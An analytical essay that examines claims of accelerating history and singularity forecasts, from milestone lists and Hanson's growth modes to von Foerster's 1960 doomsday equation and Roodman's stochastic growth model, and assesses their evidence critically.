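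However, someone in 1800 would not have used Modis's list. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) imagines a chart drawn in 1906, with the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The blog post takes this to imply a singularity in about 1945. If the gaps keep shrinking by their average factor of about 1.9, the formula for the sum of the remaining gaps instead puts the end of the series in about 1913, only seven years after the chart's imagined date. So Kelly's claim can hold if each generation chooses its own milestones, which is reasonable to expect.

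The same post objects that Kurzweil combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one event. Each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer, and if they were listed separately, about 15 years apart, the milestones would no longer fall on a straight line. The post suggests that major inventions have arrived at a roughly constant rate of one every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution. This count is as informal as Kurzweil's, but it shows how merging a few events can make a steady pace look like acceleration.

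Kurzweil's second defence concerned the meaning of "singularity". In his reply to Kelly, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he wrote that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see, and not a point of infinite growth. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth but argued that its effects are not. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, but the same percentage increase later, from 10 million to 20 million, had far greater consequences.

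This defence is coherent. A technology can pass a threshold that matters to people without its growth curve having any special point, and Kelly's argument about exponentials does not rule that out. CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces the term to the mathematics of growth rates that go to infinity, but Kurzweil is free to use it differently. If he does, though, his milestone chart no longer has anything to do with the date. A horizon depends on what a technology can do and how well people can foresee its effects, and the chart shows neither. It is therefore misleading to call the chart a countdown in its title, as Technology Liberation Front had complained.

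### Schmidhuber's list and the memory hypothesis

Schmidhuber, who had produced an accelerating list himself, gives the clearest statement of the problem. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counts back from an end date of 2040, which he calls Omega, in human lifetimes of 80 years. At 512 lifetimes before Omega, then 256, then 128 and so on, he finds an event or development that fills a major chapter in history books.

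| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Some of his entries |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 500 BCE | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
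| 8 | 1400 | Largest empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The next entries would fall in 2020, 2030 and 2035. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10% of the time left until 2040. For the entry at 1400, 10% gives a window from 1336 to 1464. Yet the Mongol Empire, evidently the large empire he means, was at its greatest extent before 1300, and the Reformation began in 1517. Both miss his date by nearly 20% of the time left. Because the windows are so wide and most contain several developments, a historian could easily find events to fit the dates.

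Schmidhuber tells readers to treat the list with some skepticism. He was born in 1963, wants to witness Omega and does not expect to live long past 2040, so he may have noticed patterns that suit his wishes and overlooked others. In his earlier paper *The New AI*, he had reached a similar date of about 2040 from milestones in computing alone, which he called a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". Schmidhuber (2012) updates the later paper. In a commentary printed with it, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues accuse him of picking the advances that suit his own kind of AI, though they commend him for admitting that desire may play a part.

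Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525 who sees printing with movable type in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, those after the Reformation add up to another 24 years, so the historian concludes that history will converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber notes that the historians Kurzweil cites in support of his pattern are all contemporary, so they may share the same bias.

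His explanation is that people may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that double in length as they go further back. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago would then get about as much memory as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, which is half as long. If people remember only one or two important events from each stretch, those events will seem to accelerate toward the present in every age. He suggests that this is why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near. The rule might apply to individuals and to whole societies and their history books.

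If Schmidhuber is right, his own list was bound to show halving intervals, because he took its entries from the chapters of history books. Books with one chapter for each doubling of age would produce that pattern whatever had happened. However, he raises the idea as a question and does not measure how much space books or people give to each period. A researcher could do this for books by counting pages per century in general histories.

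Lost evidence also makes lists of milestones seem to accelerate. Technology Liberation Front points out that someone in the early Stone Age would probably have felt that important things had happened in recent centuries, but most of the smaller inventions of that time have left no trace that we know of. Because lost evidence and lack of interest both reduce the number of entries from the distant past, even a scrupulous author would end up with a list that accelerates more than events did.

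### Whether independent lists are independent evidence

Korotayev's main defence of the milestone lists is that Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, shared no sources and still produced almost the same curve. He adds that neither had fitted his equation to the data, so neither could have been aiming for it. On both lists, the pace rose tenfold each time the distance from the present shrank to a tenth, and Korotayev writes that this makes "perfect sense" to him.

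This defence answers one accusation, that Modis might have got the pattern from an unusual set of sources or by choosing doubtful cases to suit himself. Panov used mostly Russian sources and different events, so he is unlikely to have made the same idiosyncratic errors.

But people can work independently and still select in similar ways. If two strangers in different cities list the places that matter to them, both will name many nearby and few far away. The density of places will fall with distance in both lists, even if they have no place in common, but that would not mean the world is emptier far from those cities. Modis and Panov both wanted to cover billions of years in a few dozen entries, both wrote at the beginning of the twenty-first century, and both included the last fifty years. These similarities are enough to make them choose two or three events per factor of ten, which gives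 the tenfold rise that Korotayev observed.

The close agreement between his two end dates, 2029 and 2027, has a similar explanation. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 and a final one in the 1990s, so the last gap is 45 years in one and 41 in the other. If the time left at a milestone is about twice the gap to the next one, the end date falls about 80 to 90 years after 1950, in the 2030s or around 2040. Fitting the older milestones too moves it a little earlier. The agreement therefore depends mostly on what two people writing at about the same time considered recent, and very little on the four billion years before that.

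Pooling lists by present-day authors, as Modis did, averages out their personal tastes but not their shared habit of favoring recent events, however many lists are included. To test for that habit, we need lists written in earlier periods, or counts of events that nobody chose for their importance.

### Evidence that would avoid the problem

A count avoids this problem if the person making it chooses a rule before looking at the dates and then includes every event that satisfies it. The rule must be as strict for recent events as for old ones, and the record must be about equally complete for both. Enough time should also have passed for each event's effects to be clear, and the waiting period should be the same for all events.

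Geological periods come closer to this than milestone lists do, because geologists define them from rocks and fossils rather than from their importance to humans. The nine periods from the Cambrian to the Cretaceous each lasted between about 25 and 80 million years, and the Cretaceous was the longest. They show no acceleration over more than 450 million years. In Modis's list, the three gaps that begin during those periods last 220, 71 and 84 million years, so the pace appears to jump once and then level off. The comparison is imperfect, because geological periods weren't designed to measure the pace of evolution and some of their boundaries are historical accidents. Periods get shorter after the Cretaceous, and the current epoch, the Holocene, is only about 11,700 years old. But geologists know much more about recent rocks, and the Holocene is a separate epoch partly because we live in it.

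The list of discovered chemical elements has a strict rule for what counts as an entry. Chemists and physicists discovered about 50 elements in the nineteenth century, about 30 in the twentieth and only a handful since. Discovery accelerated and then slowed. This isn't evidence about history as a whole, because stable elements run out, but it shows that a fixed rule can produce a pattern that a hand-picked list of milestones would almost never show.

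Lists from earlier centuries would give the most direct test of the two explanations. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list gives about three milestones between 1900 and 2000, but only about 0.6 between 1650 and 1750. If the acceleration is real and people judge importance consistently, a writer in 1750 should have named at most one event from the previous hundred years. If Schmidhuber is right, that writer should have named about three, most of which later authors would have dropped. The end date would then move with the date of writing instead of staying near 2029.

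One famous early list, Francis Bacon's of 1620, does not show the habit. He named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the inventions that had changed the world. The compass reached Europe in about 1190, gunpowder in about 1270 and printing in about 1450, so the gaps lengthen toward his own time, and printing was already about 170 years old when he wrote. Of the three, Modis includes only printing. Bacon's list is too short to settle anything, and he chose inventions whose origins he considered obscure, which would have excluded more recent ones. A proper test would count how many events each author placed in the hundred years before writing, using dozens of chronicles and universal histories from different centuries.

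## History as a few growth modes

Unlike milestone lists, estimates of total output don't require anyone to decide which events were important. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses such estimates to divide history into growth modes, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. The May 2000 version, one of several revisions, fits two models to the same data and gets different doubling times and a different forecast from each.

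### The data

Hanson used 54 estimates of gross world product from about two million BCE to 2000. The economic historian Brad De Long had derived most of them from population figures. Before modern times most people lived near subsistence, so output rose mainly because there were more people.

Hanson replaced Deevey's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE with just two estimates: 10,000 people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. These two numbers, together with a population of about 4 million at the start of farming, determine the growth rate for more than 99% of the period. The genetic study behind the earliest figure could not reject steady exponential growth, which is weaker than finding evidence for it.

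The recent figures also include a judgment by De Long, whose preferred series adds a further fourfold rise in output per person since 1800 as a rough allowance for goods that did not exist then.

### Two ways of joining the modes

The first model is a sum of four exponentials. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and the faster terms start so small that they make no visible difference for a long time. When a faster term overtakes the others, the whole economy's growth rate rises to match that term's.

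The second model has only three terms but lets each transition be sharp or gradual. Both models have eight adjustable numbers, and Hanson preferred the second.

| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Largest from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | 550 million BCE |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
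| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four exponentials and 1.7% for the three modes. A single hyperbola has an average error of 10%, but it has far fewer adjustable parameters.

The figure for brain size is Hanson's estimate of how fast the largest brain grew. It combines two trends from the past 550 million years rather than using the output data. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million.

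### Why industry takes over only in 2020

To join two modes x and y, the second model uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, C equals whichever mode is larger, so the economy switches abruptly when one overtakes the other. If a is close to zero, the transition is very slow. The growth rate of C shows why:

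growth of C = (xᵃ · growth of x + yᵃ · growth of y) / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

This is an average of the two growth rates, with xᵃ and yᵃ as the weights. Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the sharp transition from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry. The second value is so small that industry's weight relative to farming's takes about 220 years to rise tenfold, even though industry itself doubles every 6.3 years.

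Hanson's fitted values imply the following path, if no further mode appears:

| Year | Weight of industry | World growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% | about 150 years |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 2020 | 50% | 5.7% | 12.5 years |
| 2100 | 69% | 8.0% | 9 years |

In the model, industry becomes dominant once its term is larger than the farming term. In 2000 the world economy in Hanson's data was doubling about every 15 years. A mode that doubles every 6.3 years can produce that overall rate only if it has a little less than half the weight, so the crossing point must come slightly after 2000, in 2020.

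The date therefore does not depend on when factories overtook farms. Hanson accepts that, on this reading, much of the modern non-farming economy still belongs to the "old" mode. He suggests that the transition was slow because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better farm tools. Hunters and farmers, by contrast, competed for the same land and labour. Another, simpler reason for the gradual curve is that Britain industrialised long before China, so world totals mix countries at different stages.

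Growth should eventually approach the 6.3-year doubling time, or about 11.6% a year, but the world economy has never grown that fast for long and has not moved towards that rate so far. Roodman notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, while Hanson's curve implies that it should have grown about 2.7-fold. Continuing De Long's allowance for new goods at its average pace would raise actual growth to only about 2.3-fold. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* finds no sign of faster growth in the most advanced economies, where income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900.

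### The forecast

Hanson assumes that the next mode will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it grows than the mode before it and in how much the economy grows before the transition.

The speed-ups are similar in the three-mode fit. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 150 from brain growth to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming and 145 from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors would give the next mode a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

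The timing is much less precise. World product doubled 8.9 times during hunting and 7.6 times during farming, but by 2000 it had already doubled more than 9.2 times because of industry. By this count, the next mode was overdue before Hanson published the forecast, so he also counted how many times a mode doubles while it is the largest term. For industry, this second count starts only in 2020.

| Assumption about the current mode | Three modes | Four exponentials |
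|---|---|---|
| It adds as much growth as an earlier economic mode did | 1976, 1996 | 1963, 2032, 2066 |
| It adds as many doublings as brain growth had | 2072 | 2162 |
| It doubles as often while largest as hunting or farming did | 2067, 2075 | – |
| It doubles as often while largest as brain growth did | 2120 | – |

Hanson concluded from these dates that a transition was likely within about a century. In one illustration, the new mode starts to have a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy is growing by a larger factor than it had from two million BCE to 2040. He expected the economy to reach physical limits that would end such growth within a few decades at most, because even a mode with a doubling time of two years would complete twenty doublings in forty years.

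Hanson's forecast changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online message from June 1998, he wrote that the next transition might come within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000, he thought the doubling time might be as short as two weeks and that the world economy would "likely" see the change within a century. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he is more cautious about the evidence, writing that it "weakly suggests" the new mode, but he gives a doubling time measured in days.

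Most of the change in speed comes from the choice of model. The four-exponential fit in the May 2000 version gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, so the longest is 80 times the shortest. In the three-mode fit, the longest is less than twice the shortest.

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, repeats the forecast with inconsistent numbers. It gives the current doubling time as 15 years and past speed-ups as 60- to 250-fold, and concludes that the economy would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The shorter range follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the economy has not reached.

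### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the twentieth century with what happened.

| | Rise in world product, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|
| Four exponentials | 35-fold |
| Three modes | 22-fold |
| Actual | 37-fold |

The model he preferred did worse. Its doubling time for industry was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but it put industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. The forecast dates of 2067, 2075 and 2120 all count from 2020, so starting from 2060 would move each about 40 years later.

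The 35-fold prediction is impressive for a model that used no data from the twentieth century. But the result depends partly on De Long's allowance for new goods. If that allowance is spread evenly over the two centuries, it doubles output in the twentieth, and without it the rise would be about 19-fold.

By 1900 industrialisation was also well under way, so the test shows how well the models follow a transition that has already begun. Predicting industry from the farming era would be a harder test. A forecaster in that era who knew the fitted values for hunting and farming might have expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting. At 909 years per doubling, farming would then have given way to industry in about 3200, some 1,200 years later than the model's date of 2020. Applying the roughly 250-fold speed-up from hunting to farming would have given industry a doubling time of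 3.7 years instead of 6.3.

The timing error is smaller than it sounds, at only 1.3 doublings. For a mode that doubles every 6.3 years, the same error would be about eight years. But this is a single case, and the comparison uses values that Hanson fitted with hindsight.

### Objections to the modes

The first model's 58-year mode has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson acknowledged this and said the mode seemed only to make the transition to industry more gradual. The three-mode fit solves this problem by giving the transition its own adjustable number, but nobody has observed the full speed of its industrial mode. Its total squared error is only 8.5% smaller, so the data are only weak evidence for the model with the more dramatic forecast.

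Brain size is an even weaker part of the pattern, since the size of the largest brain on Earth is not output. Hanson acknowledges this and includes brain size as a reference for what came before the human economy. Leaving it out barely changes the predicted speed, because the other two speed-ups still give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. It affects the timing more, because under the first way of counting, brain growth gives the only date in the three-mode fit that was still in the future when Hanson wrote.

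He later extended the series further back in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post adds an era in which genomes doubled about every half billion years, before the era in which brains doubled about every 30 million. The speed-up between the two is only about 17-fold, far smaller than the others. The post also puts the start of the genome era about ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth.

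The early economic figures are also sensitive to assumptions. If the population was 10,000 in 200,000 BCE rather than in two million BCE, hunting would have a doubling time of about 22,000 years. Growth would then speed up by a factor of about 1,550 from brain growth to hunting, and by about 24 from hunting to farming. These factors would put the next doubling time between 1.5 days and three months.

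Roodman also objects that the model, taken literally, implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice. The farming term equals the hunting term in 4856 BCE, when each represents the output of roughly 5 million people. Going back in time, the farming term halves every 909 years, so it falls to one person's output by about 25,000 BCE and is smaller still before that.

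A defender can reply that the early part of each term is too small to affect the fit, so a mode could just as well begin later. Hanson suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, something outside the equation must explain when farming began, rather than the growth of the farming term.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman wrote that he finds it quite plausible that growth comes in episodes, but had seen no simple theory, in the form of equations of change, that produces them. Another commenter thought farming at least has a clear mechanism. Total food is what people find plus what they farm, so growth can jump once the farmed amount becomes large. Industry has no equally simple explanation. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says there is no very strong reason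 to expect the modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed, but still calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

Growth within a mode may not be exponential either. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. This makes a constant percentage rate a less natural starting point, but it does not refute Hanson's model, because output also depends on the number of workers and machines.

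In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, without a separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. As archaeological evidence, he cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than researchers had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds support a gradual change, but they fit his own equation poorly, because with the parameter *a* at 2.4, growth does not reach even twice the hunting rate until about 7900 BCE. His prediction instead assumes that the transition to farming was about as smooth as the one to industry.

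### A fast sector inside a slow economy

A reader of that post complained that a change "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because most people would have forgotten it by then. Hanson's paper gives a sign that people could check sooner. A new mode should exist as a small sector of the old economy, already growing at about the rate the whole economy will later reach.

For industry, Hanson proposed science as the fast sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. That is close to the doubling time the industrial economy later reached, but other measures of science give different rates. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. With several measures to choose from, one was likely to come close. Hanson says the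 match supports his interpretation only weakly.

He also warns that most fast-growing processes slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them. Computing shows that the marker can be misleading. In 2000 he noted that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades, yet world growth did not speed up over the next two decades. The quantity of computing grew enormously while its price collapsed, so its share of the economy rose far more slowly. A sector's share of total output is therefore a better guide than the quantity it produces.

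Hanson's candidate for the next mode is machinery that replaces human workers. Overcoming Bias argues that factories could double the stock of machines in weeks or months, but that more machines are of little use without more people to work with them. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, output would be proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = A · K

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is the output per machine. Reinvesting a fixed share of output then makes K grow exponentially, because extra machines no longer have to wait for extra workers. This argument does not need the historical pattern. It needs machines that can do almost all human work, and Hanson considers AI that improves AI only one of many other feedback loops that might matter.

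In 2026 the world economy is growing by roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Revenue at the leading AI developers has more than doubled each year since 2023, and the computing power of installed AI chips has grown at a similar pace. AI is therefore a fast sector in Hanson's sense. But the developers' combined revenue is still well under 1% of world output, and some of it replaces spending on other software and services or goes straight to chip makers and data centres.

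The rate also differs from his main forecast, a doubling time of two weeks. A sector that doubles in a year or less suggests a new mode that doubles about once a year, which agrees with one of the four values from the four-exponential fit. A sector doubling every two weeks would give little warning, because it could grow from $1 million in annual sales to 1% of the world economy in about 40 weeks.

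A slower-growing sector would be visible for longer. If it started at 0.1% of world output and doubled every year, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to world growth at first. It would take six to seven years to reach a tenth of the economy. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimates that an automated sector that large, doubling every one to two years, would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and about 10 points a year or two later. To reach a tenth of the economy, AI revenue would have to keep doubling long after most fast-growing sectors have slowed down.

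## Continuous acceleration without phases

Hanson's growth modes need a separate rate for each phase and a date at which one mode overtakes another. A rival account replaces these with one rule that applies at every date, under which growth speeds up whenever the population or the economy gets larger. In this account, farming and industry are periods when growth ran somewhat ahead of a single trend that was already rising.

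### Von Foerster's equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts by contrasting people with fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so each extra fly slows growth, and their numbers level off in a logistic curve. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions. If they do this well enough, the population resembles a single player in a game against nature, and each extra person may raise the growth rate.

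The three engineers wrote this as

growth rate of N = a₀ · N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. The exponent 1/k plays the same part as B, the strength of feedback from size to growth, so a very large k gives practically exponential growth and a k of 1 gives the simple hyperbola. The solution is

N = K / (t\* − t)^k

where K is another constant and t\* is the singularity date. Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. Their best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and t\* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, with a typical deviation of about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, world population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

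The decimal 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. The estimate had a margin of 5.5 years either way, too wide to identify a day, so the precision was presumably a joke. Roodman suspects the three chose t\* somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants with that value fixed.

They calculated that population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun and found a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Their paper was a response to the debate about overpopulation. They agreed with the optimists that technology would keep feeding people, since several technological revolutions had barely disturbed the curve. Our descendants would therefore be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, as the pessimists feared. To prevent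 this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding the average family to just above two children, which meant roughly halving the birth rate. They thought people could avoid the outcome, so the date was more a warning than a prediction.

They defended the calculation as reliable, however. They argued that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that in 1960 they needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That 4% refers to calendar years, over which the extrapolated population rose from less than three billion to infinity.

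### What had happened by November 2026

The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If t\* were 5.5 years later and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would still have predicted about 33 billion people by that date.

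| Year | Von Foerster's formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula did well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population didn't fall behind it until about 1993. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year, according to an ABC News figure cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

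The size of a population can thus stay near a hyperbola for thirty years after growth has stopped accelerating, so the growth rate gives an earlier warning. On any hyperbolic curve,

years left before t\* = 1 / (B × growth rate)

With B at about 1, the 1963 growth rate of 2.3% implied a singularity 43 years later, in 2006. Population now grows by a little under 0.9% a year, which implies a singularity almost 120 years away. As long as growth keeps slowing, the time left until t\* increases.

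The current official projection has no such date. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that population will peak within this century, up from about 30% in its outlook a decade earlier. Associated Press' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, with a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The United Nations still presented this edition as its flagship projection in September 2026.

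Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reports the view of Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, that von Foerster built the equation to make the result inevitable. Woolhouse is right that no positive value of k lets growth slow down, so the fit could not have revealed a coming peak. But the date did depend on the data, because a population that had grown almost exponentially for two thousand years would have produced a very large k and put t\* in the remote future.

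### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster's coalitions explain only loosely why more people should mean faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact mechanism, with three steps, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

First, more people produce more ideas. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it. If A is the level of technology, p is population and g is a constant, then

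growth rate of A = g · p

Second, better technology produces more food from the same land. With a fixed amount of land, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same fields adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore A · p^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls with population.

Third, population grows until output per person is back at subsistence, as Malthus argued. Holding output per person constant makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. Combining this with the first step gives

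growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] · p

This is the hyperbola with B = 1. It doesn't require anyone to get richer or anything special to happen when farming or industry begins.

Kremer tested the relation on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman quotes two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, the second from data that stop in 1960. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a fitted curve. However, there are very few regions to compare, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

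The third step has since failed. Higher income used to let more children survive, but it now goes with smaller families. Roodman cites a fall in the world's fertility rate from 4.97 children per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) points out that the population boom came from medicine, hygiene and food keeping more children alive, not from couples deciding to have more. Once more children survived, and as contraception and city life spread, couples had fewer. Roodman favours an explanation by the economist Oded Galor, in which advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

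Under Kremer's first equation, technology grows exponentially if population stops growing, and more and more slowly if population shrinks. The feedback could continue in another form, because a richer world can pay for more researchers, schools and equipment even with the same number of people. That is a reason to look for acceleration in output instead of population.

### Roodman's random shocks

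Roodman fitted such a model to gross world product in a paper that he wrote in 2020 and posted to a preprint server in May 2026. Put informally, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s and B are the constants of his general growth formula, and δ is a steady loss, as when people forget skills or buildings decay. The shocks are new in this field. Kremer had added a separate error to each observation, whereas Roodman's shocks act at every instant and alter everything that follows. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. The model therefore describes many possible histories. In one the wheel arrives a thousand years early, and in another it never arrives.

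His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. He starts in 10,000 BCE because language may have changed how growth works, and he avoids yearly figures because booms and recessions could distort the estimate. On these data, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinite output by 2047. That date has a standard error of eight years and changes with the data used.

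| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output, from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

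The fourth row is the most damaging, because adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moved the median from 2031 to 2047, a delay of 16 years from 19 years of new data. The date in the population row has also moved later. The same kind of curve that gave von Foerster 2026 now gives 2175. The programme of the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna includes "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

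The forecast went wrong because the model starts from the size of the economy and uses the growth rate that usually goes with that size, even if actual growth is much slower. The model put the infinite point in 2047, which was 28 years away in 2019. With B at 0.55, the formula for the years left requires the world economy to have been growing by about 6.5% a year already. It had doubled over the previous 19 years, which is about 3.7% a year.

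Roodman's own checks show the same weakness. For each date, he calculated where actual output fell within the range that the model predicted from the previous observation. If the model were right, high and low results would occur in random order. Instead, the results rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall steadily from 1960 on. The pattern is stronger when he refits the model at each date to earlier data, and the refitted model predicts neither industrialisation nor the slower growth of recent decades.

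### The probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ and the meaning of infinity

Starting from 2019, Roodman's preferred fit gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. This probability is so small because the economy is now far too large for shocks of the usual size to reverse its growth. In his fit to the million-year series, growth without shocks outweighs decay once world output exceeds about $77 million a year, which some 190,000 people would produce at the subsistence income he assumes. Output in 2019 was almost a million times that threshold.

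This probability accounts for chance within the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Someone who sees even a 1% chance that the equation will stop holding and growth will then level off should put the probability of no explosion at about 1%, which is 10⁶⁷ times as high. Since output cannot become infinite, the equation must stop holding at some point.

The same model gives odd results for the distant past. In the million-year fit, a world starting from the output of one million BCE has a 97.8% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman offers two explanations. One is that our ancestors were very lucky, and only the descendants of lucky ancestors are around to study the question. The other, which he thinks is surely true, is that the model leaves out something substantial.

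He treats the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies, and names three things it neglects. Investment and invention take time, so a rule that works at 1% growth a year may fail at 1% an hour. People would change how much they consume and invest if growth became extreme. And the energy reaching the Earth's surface from the Sun and the planet's interior limits what an economy on Earth can do. The delays in investment and invention would still allow output to become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of such an increase. The energy limit could turn growth into collapse. In one simulation he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output rose as before, then fell rapidly to zero as resources ran out.

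He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. This is a much weaker claim than predicting an explosion in 2047, because it gives no date and covers both boom and collapse. It is also easier to defend, although the collapse in his simulation follows from a damage rate he chose for illustration rather than estimated from data.

### Guesses about ancient population

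All these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman and Kremer both take most of their pre-1900 population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman notes that published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but that this is partly because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

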